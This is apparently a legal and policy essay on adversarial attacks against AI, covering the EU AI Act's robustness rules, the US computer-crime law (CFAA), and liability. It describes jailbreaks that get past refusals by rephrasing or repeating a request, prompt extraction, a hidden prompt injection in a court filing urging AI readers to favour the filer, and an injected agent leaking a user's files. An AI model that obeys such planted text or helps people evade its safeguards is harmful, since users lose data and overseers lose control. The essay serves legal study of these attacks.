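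Article 15 doesn't apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I. Those laws include the EU's approval rules for motor vehicles, so a carmaker that uses the same model to read signs isn't directly subject to the article. The best-known example in research on adversarial examples, a car that misreads a stop sign, therefore doesn't fall directly under Article 15. According to the Omnibus, the laws for Section B products will eventually include requirements corresponding to those in Articles 8 to 15.

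### How resilient is resilient?

Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as a stricter standard than "resilient". They suggest that the standards may differ because a provider can mostly control errors and faults but not what attackers do.

This reasoning works for a software fault but not for a dirty road sign, since the provider controls neither the weather nor vandals. Predictability would be a better reason, because an attacker, unlike dirt, may study the model and adapt after the provider improves it.

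The wording also allows the opposite reading, because "as resilient as possible" could excuse a provider that has done everything possible and still failed, while "resilient" has no such qualification. The next sentence of paragraph 5 weakens this argument, because it requires only that technical solutions be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues add that other articles limit both duties. Providers must take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act allows some risk to remain even then.

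No provider could promise complete resistance to adversarial examples. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench fails on about a quarter of altered pictures. If paragraph 5 required a perfect score, no image classifier could be sold for a high-risk use. Neither paragraph sets a minimum score, which leaves open how high a score each use requires.

How to score robustness is also unsettled. According to Nolte and colleagues, researchers often compare a model's accuracy on ordinary and altered inputs, and count a smaller gap as better. The best CIFAR-10 model scores 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.28% on altered ones, a gap of about 18 points. A hypothetical model scoring 50% and 45% would have a gap of only 5 points, although it makes far more mistakes on both kinds of image. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the measure that makes its product look good,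 and want the standards to specify which measure to use.

Article 15 also requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle". The Act defines neither term. Researchers often measure consistency by how much a score varies over time, but a model's score against attacks can fall even if nobody changes the model. For example, a classifier sold in 2028 may score much lower if a research team publishes a stronger attack in 2029. It is unclear whether a regulator would call this inconsistent performance.

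### The model makes the mistake, but the system has the duty

Paragraph 5 describes an adversarial example as an input designed to make the AI *model* err, but it requires the AI *system* to be resilient. The system may also contain cameras, databases, a user interface and software that checks the model's output, so it may still work correctly when the model errs.

In the roadworks example, suppose the model misreads the taped sign 80% of the time, and the comparison with the plan catches 95% of those errors. The display then shows the wrong limit in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of cases. Papers on adversarial examples would normally report the 80%, because they test models rather than whole systems.

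Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 requires assessing each component separately and then combining the results into one for the system. They base this on paragraph 5, which lists training data, pre-trained components, models and inputs as separate targets.

Combining separate scores is risky when assessing attacks. An attacker who can also edit the roadworks plan may change it to 80 before applying the tape, and then the comparison catches nothing. The system's failure rate returns to 80%, although neither component performs worse on its own test. Nolte and colleagues mention that dependencies between components can complicate the assessment. Testing the whole system against an attacker who knows about both steps would reveal this problem.

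The distinction can also hurt a provider with a good model. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 gives little protection if an attacker can log in to the camera and replace the entire picture. Paragraph 5 also covers that attack, because the system is vulnerable even though the attack uses no adversarial example.

### "Model flaws" and vulnerabilities specific to AI

Paragraph 5 ends its list of AI-specific threats with "model flaws", a term the Act doesn't define. Nolte and colleagues found no established equivalent in machine-learning research. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programming mistake, but the attacks earlier in the list exploit models that work as designed. A network that reads tape as part of a digit, for example, doesn't necessarily contain a programming error.

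The term "model flaws" adds little about adversarial examples if it means only bugs. If it means any tendency to give wrong answers, it also covers the model's misreading of the grimy sign, so the paragraph about attacks again covers accidents. Nolte and colleagues propose an intermediate meaning, in which a model flaw is a flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This keeps the term within cybersecurity, but "AI-specific vulnerability" is also undefined.

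They suggest identifying AI-specific vulnerabilities by imagining the AI model replaced with something that isn't AI, such as rules written by a person, and asking whether the vulnerability would disappear. If the motorway operator took every speed limit from a hand-written list of sites, tape on a sign would have no effect, so the vulnerability to tape is AI-specific. The operator would still have a problem if someone stole a camera password, which is therefore not an AI-specific vulnerability.

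However, the answer depends on the replacement. If the operator instead used a hand-written program that recognises an 8 by checking whether both loops are closed, tape could fool that program too, and the vulnerability would no longer count as AI-specific. The test needs a rule about which replacement to consider, and Nolte and colleagues leave it to the technical standards to define these terms.

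### The Cybersecurity Act includes accidents

The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which predates the AI Act, defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected people from cyber threats. A cyber threat can be any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt those systems. Nolte and colleagues point out that this includes accidents, whereas Article 15 of the AI Act covers accidents under robustness and only deliberate acts under cybersecurity.

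The conflict has practical consequences because the AI Act links the two laws. Under Article 42(2), a high-risk system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Suppose the roadworks system has a certificate based on tests with both dirty and taped signs. On the AI Act's narrow meaning, the certificate counts only for the taped signs, and the provider has to prove again that the system can cope with dirty ones. On the broader meaning, the provider could argue that the certificate covers both. Nolte and colleagues take the link as a sign that the broader meaning applies, but this reading makes the AI Act's division between robustness and cybersecurity harder to maintain.

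The Omnibus adds a similar link to the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that satisfies the conditions in that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the Omnibus repeats it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. According to the Omnibus, the rule applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. A declaration that covers only passwords and software updates should therefore not count as evidence that the model resists adversarial examples, such as those made with tape.

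### When the attacker is the user

"Unauthorised third parties" describes the person with the tape and the author of a web page containing a hidden prompt injection fairly well. But someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is often a customer with permission to use it. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness because jailbreaks bypass safety restrictions, but the wording of paragraph 5 makes it unclear whether they are covered. A provider could argue that a customer is not a third party, and a regulator could reply that the customer had no authority to bypass the restrictions.

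Article 55 avoids this problem for the most capable general-purpose models. It requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The accompanying recital lists the circumvention of safety measures among the threats, regardless of who is responsible.

Article 55 has no counterpart to the duty in Article 15(4) about accidental errors, so the models it covers face no explicit requirement to withstand unusual or noisy data, as Nolte and colleagues observe. If a language model gives a dangerous answer because of a user's typing error, no robustness requirement applies to the model itself, whereas the cybersecurity duty applies if an attacker designed the input to produce that answer. A company that builds the model into a high-risk system must also meet Article 15.

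The Omnibus deals with jailbreaks more directly in a new prohibition, which applies from 2 December 2026. It concerns AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. According to the European Union's explanation, the rule covers foreseeable circumvention of those safeguards that doesn't require significant technical modification.

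This test depends on how easy and predictable the circumvention is. If thousands of users get a forbidden image by adding the same well-known phrase, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. It is probably neither if a researcher gets one such image after weeks of work with a specially modified copy of the model. The number of attempts matters again, because a request that succeeds once in a hundred tries is hard for one person to reproduce but easy for a program that can repeat it many times. The rule doesn't set a success rate above which an outcome becomes "reproducible".

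### Late standards and later duties

The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025. Its request included specifications for robustness and for cybersecurity. These were supposed to supply much of the detail missing from Article 15, such as which attacks to test against and how to score the results.

The standards were late, and the Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, gives this as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The December 2027 date would apply to the roadworks system.

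The Omnibus also exempts some systems from Article 15 for longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A classifier that went on sale in November 2027 with no defence against adversarial examples could therefore stay on sale without one. Providers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

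Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. The Omnibus moves machinery to Section B of Annex I, alongside motor vehicles, and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Whether a robot arm must withstand adversarial examples will then depend on how closely those requirements follow Article 15(5).

### When a law borrows a voluntary glossary

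Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document "adversarial testing". Nolte and colleagues give red teaming as an example, and note that in AI the term usually means simulating attacks on a model, while in traditional cybersecurity it means testing an entire system or network. A developer that tries 10,000 jailbreaks on its model but never tests the servers that store its parameters has done only the first kind of testing.

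In the US, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that found and cured a violation through adversarial testing or red teaming, as NIST defines or uses those terms. Texas's House Bill 149, passed in 2025, contains a similar defence for violations found through testing, including adversarial and red-team testing, but doesn't define either term.

In a footnote to the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues state that the report "does not establish any legal standard or any other legal requirement or defense". A legislature can still give NIST's words legal force, because that force would come from the statute. But Vassilev and colleagues wrote the glossary as a starting point for a shared vocabulary, and it may not be precise enough to decide court cases.

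A court consulting this glossary would find an entry for red teaming but none for adversarial testing. Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, including unwanted behaviour and the risk of misuse, and "often" uses adversarial methods. Because of the word "often", a company could do red teaming without making any adversarial examples. For example, a lender could organise its staff to submit ordinary loan applications and look for unfair refusals. Under a law about discrimination, this might be more useful than adding calculated noise to the applicants' data.

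The Texas wording does not define adversarial testing, so a company could argue that a few hours of informal attempts to trick its chatbot qualify. A court might consult NIST anyway, or ask expert witnesses, who disagree about whether an adversarial example needs an original input, a small change or a successful result.

Even when a law clearly refers to NIST, it may be unclear which edition applies. Vassilev and colleagues published the current report in March 2025. NIST replaced the file with a corrected one on 1 April, and on 3 June it announced an error in the index of attacks, which a later version may fix. A law tied to a dated edition keeps that edition's mistakes. If the law follows whatever NIST currently publishes, NIST can alter a company's legal defence by changing the glossary, without a vote in the state legislature.

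## Crime and liability when a model is fooled

Someone who causes a crash by putting stickers on a stop sign has probably committed a crime, but it may not be a computer crime. The difference affects the possible sentence, who can sue, and whether researchers who test such attacks have to worry about prosecution.

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, under which prosecutors can bring charges and victims can sue. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) repeat the popular story that the law came about because President Reagan watched *War Games*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer. The law still fits that kind of break-in best.

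### Access and damage

Two provisions matter most for adversarial examples. Section 1030(a)(2) makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information by doing so. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) makes it an offence to knowingly transmit a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information.

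Courts interpret "computer" broadly enough to cover mobile phones, and the word would almost certainly cover a car's vision system. The harder questions are what the attacker did to the computer and whether that counts as damage. The table applies the two provisions to three adversarial examples.

| Question | Stickers on a road sign | Altered picture uploaded to a website's filter | Pattern worn in front of a shop's camera |
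|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker access a computer? | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Is the access unauthorised? | Doesn't arise | Not if the site lets the attacker upload pictures | Doesn't arise |
| Does the attacker obtain information? | No | Perhaps the filter's answer | No |
| Does the attacker transmit information, code or a command? | Only if light reaching a camera counts | Yes | Only if light reaching a camera counts |
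| Does the attacker cause damage? | Only if a wrong output impairs "integrity" | Only if a wrong output impairs "integrity" | Only if a wrong output impairs "integrity" |

The last row is the most important, because the second provision doesn't require access. When a car misreads the stop sign, its software is unchanged and its camera has accurately recorded the sign and the stickers, so only the label is wrong. The attacker has damaged nothing if "integrity" means only that nobody has tampered with the stored data or the program, but if it also means that the system's information is correct, the label "speed limit 45" is damaged information.

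Machine-learning researchers tend to use "integrity" in the second sense, and NIST's report classifies evasion as an integrity violation. But that sense would make the CFAA very broad. Someone who enters a false date of birth on a website has knowingly transmitted information and made a record incorrect, but few people would call that hacking.

### Radio signals and a poker machine

Court decisions from before the recent growth of machine learning give some support to both sides. Calo and colleagues describe *United States v. Mitra*, in which a court treated a radio signal that jammed police and emergency communications as a transmission under the Act. In *Pulte Homes*, the court counted large volumes of emails and phone calls as damage because they reduced a company's ability to use its systems. In *Fink v. Time Warner Cable*, an internet provider had sent signals to customers' computers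 to slow file sharing, and the court held that a transmission doesn't have to be malicious.

If a radio signal can be a transmission, perhaps light from a sticker can be one too. But the victims in *Mitra* and *Pulte Homes* lost some use of their systems, so availability was impaired. A car that misreads one sign can still read others, so a prosecutor would have to rely on impaired integrity instead.

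*United States v. Kane* is closer to an adversarial example. The defendant discovered that a video poker machine would declare him the winner if he pressed its buttons in a particular order. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but refused to apply the CFAA, because he hadn't bypassed any security. He had given the machine inputs it was built to accept, but chose them to make it give the wrong result. The decision is unpublished, so it has little weight as precedent. The machine's fault was also an ordinary bug, unlike the errors of a trained model.

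### Three attempts to apply the law

Calo and colleagues applied the CFAA to five invented scenarios, three of which involve adversarial examples. In the first, a violent man buys a television advertisement and hides a sound in it that no person would recognise as speech. The sound causes his former partner's voice assistant to publish her location. In the second, the founder of a driverless-car company learns how to alter a stop sign so that cars speed up. He takes his own cars off the road and alters signs near a competitor's plant, and someone is injured. In the third, a shoplifter wears make-up that causes a face-recognition system to identify her as another person, although she looks like herself to the staff.

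They found good arguments on each side. The sound could be a transmitted command, and the sign could transmit information to the car. If the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car and changing its software, the CFAA would almost certainly apply. But nobody in these scenarios bypassed a security measure. The voice assistant was built to obey sounds, and treating a change to the visible world as equivalent to sending malicious code seems a stretch.

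They were most concerned about the comparison between the sign and the make-up. A judge might want to punish the founder and leave people free to avoid surveillance, but the two acts look very similar under the CFAA. Although the shoplifter may put what she likes on her face and the founder has no right to alter a stop sign, that difference doesn't settle the matter. The Act's test is whether there was authorisation to damage the computer, and neither of them had the computer owner's permission to make it fail.

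If altering the sign is a crime under the CFAA, wearing make-up to avoid recognition by government cameras at an airport might be one too. Calo and colleagues point out that the Act also punishes attempts. It is unclear whether a person who wears the make-up all day has attempted to attack every camera they pass, or whether someone who alters a sign has attempted to attack every car, including those with human drivers.

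Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, were more confident that the law could apply. One of their scenarios is a cheque altered so that a bank's image-recognition system reads a larger amount. They suggest a prosecutor could call the altered image "code", because the system converts it to code, and call the bank's lost money "damage". They say a prosecutor could argue the same about stickers on a stop sign. Calling the image code is plausible, especially since the Act also covers "information", but the argument for damage is weak, because the Act's definition of damage concerns data and systems, and paying out too much money doesn't in itself impair either.

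Two of these researchers came to the opposite conclusion in a later paper, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020). The paper considers a paying customer who sends queries to an online image-recognition service. At the time, federal appeals courts disagreed about what counted as exceeding authorised access. Four followed a broad reading, which covered using permitted access for an improper purpose, such as one that broke the terms of service. Three followed a narrow reading, which required the user to get past a technical barrier. The table gives some of the results.

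| Attack | Exceeds access, narrow reading | Exceeds access, broad reading | Causes damage by transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, including adversarial examples | No | No | No |
| Model stealing | No | Possible | No |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Reprogramming | No | Yes | Yes |

The "no" for evasion under the broad reading depends on the contract. The paper assumed terms based on Google's, which banned reverse engineering and disrupting the service but not misleading inputs. If the terms had also banned misleading inputs, the answer might have been "possible".

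The last row is hard to reconcile with the first. In a reprogramming attack, the attacker uses specially designed queries to make a model do a different task, such as counting squares instead of classifying pictures. Siva Kumar and colleagues treat this as impairing the system's integrity or availability. But the attacker only sends inputs and doesn't change the model's parameters, just as in an evasion attack. The answer should probably be the same for both attacks, unless the queries use up so much capacity that other customers notice.

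### What *Van Buren* changed

The Supreme Court resolved part of this disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up information in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access.

This largely removes the broad reading. A person who is allowed to use a computer system doesn't violate the first provision just by using it in a way its owner dislikes. To violate it, they have to enter a part that is off limits to them. Someone who uploads an adversarial picture through a website's normal upload page therefore seems safe under that provision, even if the terms of service forbid the upload.

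*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that the Court did not hold that only technical barriers can put part of a system off limits. The case also didn't involve the damage provision, which is more likely to apply to a road sign. But the Court described damage under the Act as technological harm, such as corrupted files. That makes it harder to argue that a bank's loss on a misread cheque is damage.

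In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues correctly predicted that the Court would choose the narrow reading. They also expected this reading to improve security, because companies that could no longer threaten people over terms of service would have to build better defences. The second prediction is harder to check, but a lack of legal incentive can't be the main obstacle to better defences, since years of research haven't produced a reliable one even against small changes to pictures.

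### Can a prompt be a break-in?

Whether jailbreaking a language model violates the CFAA depends on whether it gets the user into a part of the system that is off limits. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that it probably doesn't. Suppose a model refuses to write a password-cracking tool, but writes one when the user claims to be teaching a class and asks for an example. The user got around a weak restriction by asking a different question, without stealing a password or bypassing any restriction in the code. If the user then breaks into another company's computers with the tool, the break-in may violate the CFAA, but the jailbreak still doesn't.

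The same paper describes the opposing argument, that a developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests has added a technical safeguard, and a user who defeats it has reached material it was meant to block. This argument is better than one based on terms of service because it doesn't depend on a contract. Under the working definition, a jailbreak is an input designed to defeat that safeguard, so the user can hardly claim to have done it by accident.

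But a refusal is a poor barrier to access. Ordinary users can get past one without trying, for instance by putting a request in the past tense. Repeating a refused request many times can also work, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. If refusals set the limits of authorised access, the same prompt could be permitted or criminal depending on how the model happened to answer.

The law professor Orin Kerr offers a clearer test in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026). He reads two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, as making authentication the key distinction. An owner's limits matter if users have to log in, but not if the site is open to everyone. On this view, a public chatbot with no login has no access barrier for a jailbreak to bypass. It is less clear how the test applies once someone has logged in legitimately.

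A lawsuit filed in Massachusetts in February 2025 alleged both kinds of conduct. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, claimed that a competitor had used another person's professional identification to gain access to the chatbot and had then used prompts to extract its hidden instructions. Using someone else's identification is a familiar kind of unauthorised access, so a court could rule for OpenEvidence without deciding whether a prompt alone can count as unauthorised access.

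### Who is accessing the computer when an agent acts

The most important recent decision involves Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI agents off Amazon's site, then sued under the CFAA in November 2025. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop. McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, complained that the judge hadn't considered whether the assistant was more like a browser or a human helper using the customer's password.

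The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August 2026. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the decision depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Following *Van Buren*, the court treated "access" as entering a computer system and concluded that the user was the one who entered.

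Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* adds that the court read the Act's word "whoever" to mean a person, not a software tool. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They limited the decision to the facts before them. In *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF*, Crocker (2026) welcomed the ruling as a commonsense technical reading of the Act.

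The reasoning in the case matters for prompt injection, although nobody in the case had fooled a model. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction on a web page, and a visitor's agent obeys it and sends the attacker the visitor's private files. The attacker never connects to the visitor's computer. If access means entering a system, the attacker could argue, as Perplexity did, that someone else entered it.

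This argument should probably fail, because Perplexity's assistant was following the user's wishes and an injected agent is not. Kerr argues that someone who uses another person's password is authorised only while acting on that person's behalf. He compares this to a case in which a court held that an employee who had a key to his employer's home to feed the pets trespassed when he used it to enter for another purpose. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction has likewise stopped acting for its user. Software can't be a defendant, however, so a court would have to hold that the attacker had gained access through it. The damage provision avoids that problem if the agent deletes files, but not if it only copies them.

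### Crimes that don't depend on hacking

Musser and colleagues report that many attacks on AI systems may not need unauthorised access. The workshop nevertheless recommended against a new offence. Its participants thought that other laws probably already covered malicious attacks, and that a ban on "AI hacking" would be too broad, as critics have long said of the CFAA. A careless definition could, for example, make the person in sunglasses a criminal.

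Their main example is an altered stop sign. They suggest that if bystanders were hurt, a prosecutor would have trouble using the CFAA but little trouble with a charge such as endangerment. If an attack causes financial loss, as with the cheque, wire fraud is a likely charge. Siva Kumar and colleagues, writing in 2018, also expected that charge.

Some laws ban the physical tampering itself. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere with a traffic sign intentionally and without good reason, if a reasonable person would find it obviously dangerous. The court must also consider what the accused knew, so someone who designed stickers to fool cars couldn't rely on their appearance, even if they looked harmless because the word "STOP" was still readable.

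The UK's rules on number plates fit adversarial patterns less well. They forbid treating a plate in a way that makes it harder to read by eye or stops a camera from taking a true image of it. This covers a spray that overexposes the photograph. If an adversarial pattern leaves the plate readable, the camera may take a true image that the model then misreads. The camera rule covers only the accuracy of the photograph, though other rules about a plate's design may still forbid the pattern.

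Courts can also protect themselves from attacks aimed at their own software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*, a man hid text in a court filing that told any AI model reading it to take his side, and odd white spaces in the document revealed the hidden text. He was entitled to file documents, so this would be hard to call unauthorised access. Judges can use their ordinary powers to deal with deceptive filings, whether the intended reader is a person or a model.

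The best argument for changing the anti-hacking law, the CFAA, is that similar conduct should have similar consequences. Two people may cause the same kind of crash, one by changing a car's software and the other by changing a sign. Only the first person clearly faces a charge under the CFAA, and only that person's victim can clearly sue under it. Endangerment laws may also carry lower penalties, and they don't help a company whose system is fooled repeatedly without endangering anyone.

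This argument has some force, but the two acts aren't quite the same, because the car with altered software remains unsafe until someone repairs it, while the other car works normally once it has passed the sign. A new offence could be limited to people who intend to endanger life, which would exclude wearing sunglasses or make-up. But it would then mostly punish what endangerment laws already cover, so the workshop's recommendation seems right for physical attacks. The case for reform is stronger for prompt injections used to steal information, because a court might find neither access nor damage.

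### The UK and Europe

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may cover adversarial examples more easily than the CFAA does. Section 3 applies to a person who knowingly does an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer", intending to impair the operation of a computer or program or the reliability of data. It doesn't require the person to gain access or transmit anything, and "reliability" is closer to correctness than the CFAA's term, "integrity". A court would still have to decide whether putting tape on a sign is an act in relation to a computer. If the section is read broadly enough to include the tape, it could also include make-up worn to fool a face-recognition system.

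European law is closer to American law. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, defines illegal access as access to a computer system "without right". A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise both access that breaches a security measure and serious interference with a system's functioning. Causing a model to misread a single sign doesn't clearly count as either.

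### Protection for researchers

A researcher who tests someone else's model might do exactly what an attacker would do. The CFAA has no exemption for research, and Calo and colleagues recommended adding one. Without an exemption, a company can still protect researchers by inviting them to test its systems, which makes the testing authorised.

*Van Buren* reduced the risk for researchers who merely break a website's terms. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice also told its lawyers not to prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. But this policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it without a vote in Congress. Its protection also depends on what counts as security research. Making a face-recognition system misidentify people fairly clearly tests its security, but checking whether a chatbot can be prompted to tell rude jokes may not.

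The Digital Millennium Copyright Act was another worry because it forbids bypassing certain technical measures that protect copyrighted works. The Act exempts some encryption research, and researchers and the Justice Department asked the US Copyright Office to consider exempting AI research as well. In 2024 the Office took the position that getting around a model's guardrails is not the kind of bypassing the Act forbids, so no exemption was necessary.

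The remaining law is mostly private law. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* reports that claims for breach of contract and trespass have begun to replace claims under the CFAA. Companies can also close a researcher's account without going to court. In 2024, OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to make one of its models reveal its hidden reasoning. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* found no case up to 2024 in which a model's creator had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use.

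### Negligence

An injured person may prefer to sue the company whose model failed rather than the attacker, who may be unknown or have no money. To prove negligence, the injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm.

In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues considered a consumer drone that injures someone after an adversarial example fools its image recognition. Even the best available model makes some errors, and they cite Gilmer and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples will exist as long as a model makes errors. If having such errors were enough to prove negligence, nobody could sell a drone with a camera without being negligent. A court would need to know what a careful manufacturer does, and at the time there was no industry standard to consult.

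Some US courts approach this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. A company is careless if

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose checking every sign against a map would cost a carmaker $20 per car. If the chance that an altered sign causes a crash during a car's life is 1 in 100,000, and a crash costs $1 million, the expected harm is $10 per car, and the company can skip the check without being negligent. If someone then puts a printable sticker design online and the chance rises to 1 in 20,000, the expected harm rises to $50, and skipping the check becomes negligent.

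These numbers are invented, and the probability of a real attack would be very hard to estimate. Apruzzese and colleagues found little evidence of calculated attacks in practice, which a company could use in its defence. But the map would also help when signs are dirty or missing, and a court should count those benefits too. The company may therefore be negligent for failing to prevent ordinary accidents, even if attacks are rare.

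A carmaker can no longer easily claim that nobody could have foreseen stickers on a stop sign, since researchers published the experiment in 2017. It can still argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause of the crash, much as it could if the attacker had removed the sign. Courts have long disagreed about when a company should be liable for crimes by strangers.

The drone case is further complicated because the manufacturer may have taken a model from academic researchers, converted it to run on different software, and hosted it on another company's servers. The model's weakness may come from one of these steps or from all of them together.

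Compensation is harder to win for financial losses than for injuries. Under the US economic loss rule, a person generally can't sue in negligence for a purely financial loss. A bank that pays too much on an altered cheque would have to rely on its contract with the software vendor, and that contract probably disclaims responsibility. Musser and colleagues report that, for reasons like these, almost no US cases lead to a clear ruling on liability for security failures. That weakens their advice to let the courts work out the law, at least for civil claims.

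### Defective products

A person injured by a defective product doesn't normally have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. US courts have generally not held software vendors liable under product law for attacks on their software, but Siva Kumar and colleagues thought this might change because machine-learning products can cause physical harm.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding this.

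Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause an injury, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced. Suppose a car misreads a sign that someone altered with stickers, causing €400,000 of harm, and a court considers that person three-quarters to blame. If the car was defective, the injured person can still recover all €400,000 from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover some of it from the attacker. The 1985 directive had the same rule, so only the rule's clear application to software is new.

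The outcome then depends on whether the car was defective, and the rule about third parties doesn't help decide that. People may be entitled to expect a car to stop at a sign with a few stickers on it, as human drivers easily do. They are less clearly entitled to expect it to withstand a pattern that took an expert months to calculate. A court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements, so the vague word "resilient" in Article 15 of the AI Act could affect compensation.

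Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit it. The defence is unlikely to work for adversarial examples in general, because researchers have known about them for more than a decade. The lack of a reliable remedy doesn't help the manufacturer, since the defence depends on whether the defect could be discovered.

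### Promises about robustness

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices before anyone is injured. It has long treated a failure to take reasonable security measures as unfair. Calo and colleagues suggest it could do the same when a product is too easy to fool. They admit that this looks inconsistent with their warning against treating tricking as hacking, but say the FTC could create a separate category for poor resistance to known attacks.

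The FTC's power to do this is uncertain. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted the agency's authority over companies' security, and in 2018 another assumed it without deciding the question. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in an environmental case that agencies need clear permission from Congress to make rules on some major economic questions. Musser and colleagues think this reasoning could also affect the FTC's security cases.

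A case about deception is easier, because the FTC only has to compare a company's claims with its evidence. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of face-recognition software, of, among other things, claiming without adequate evidence that photos and videos couldn't fool its system. The company agreed to settle. A year earlier, Musser and colleagues knew of no case about vulnerable AI systems, but they predicted that companies could get into trouble over exaggerated claims.

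How a company words its claim matters here, because a customer could reasonably take "resists adversarial attacks" to include stickers and disguises. That claim is untrue and hard to check, whereas "correct on 75% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack at 8/255" may be true and is easy to check.

### What a better definition would change

Copying NIST's definition of an adversarial example into the CFAA wouldn't help a court much, because the offence depends on other words. The court could say with confidence that the altered stop sign was an adversarial example, but it would still have to decide whether the founder had transmitted anything to the car and whether a wrong label was damage.

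Congress could more usefully define "damage" by stating whether it includes a wrong output from a program that nobody has altered. This gap matters now because an attacker can cause a serious error in a machine learning system without changing the system. Congress could also state whether a model's refusal limits what its users are authorised to access. The Justice Department's research policy also lacks a definition of a security flaw in a model whose designers expect it to make some mistakes.

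Many of the other difficulties also arise outside machine learning, and even a perfect definition of adversarial examples would not resolve them. Courts were arguing about terms of service long before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. The economic loss rule would block the bank's negligence claim even if the fault were an ordinary software bug. The FTC's authority and a company's responsibility for other people's crimes are disputed in other settings too.
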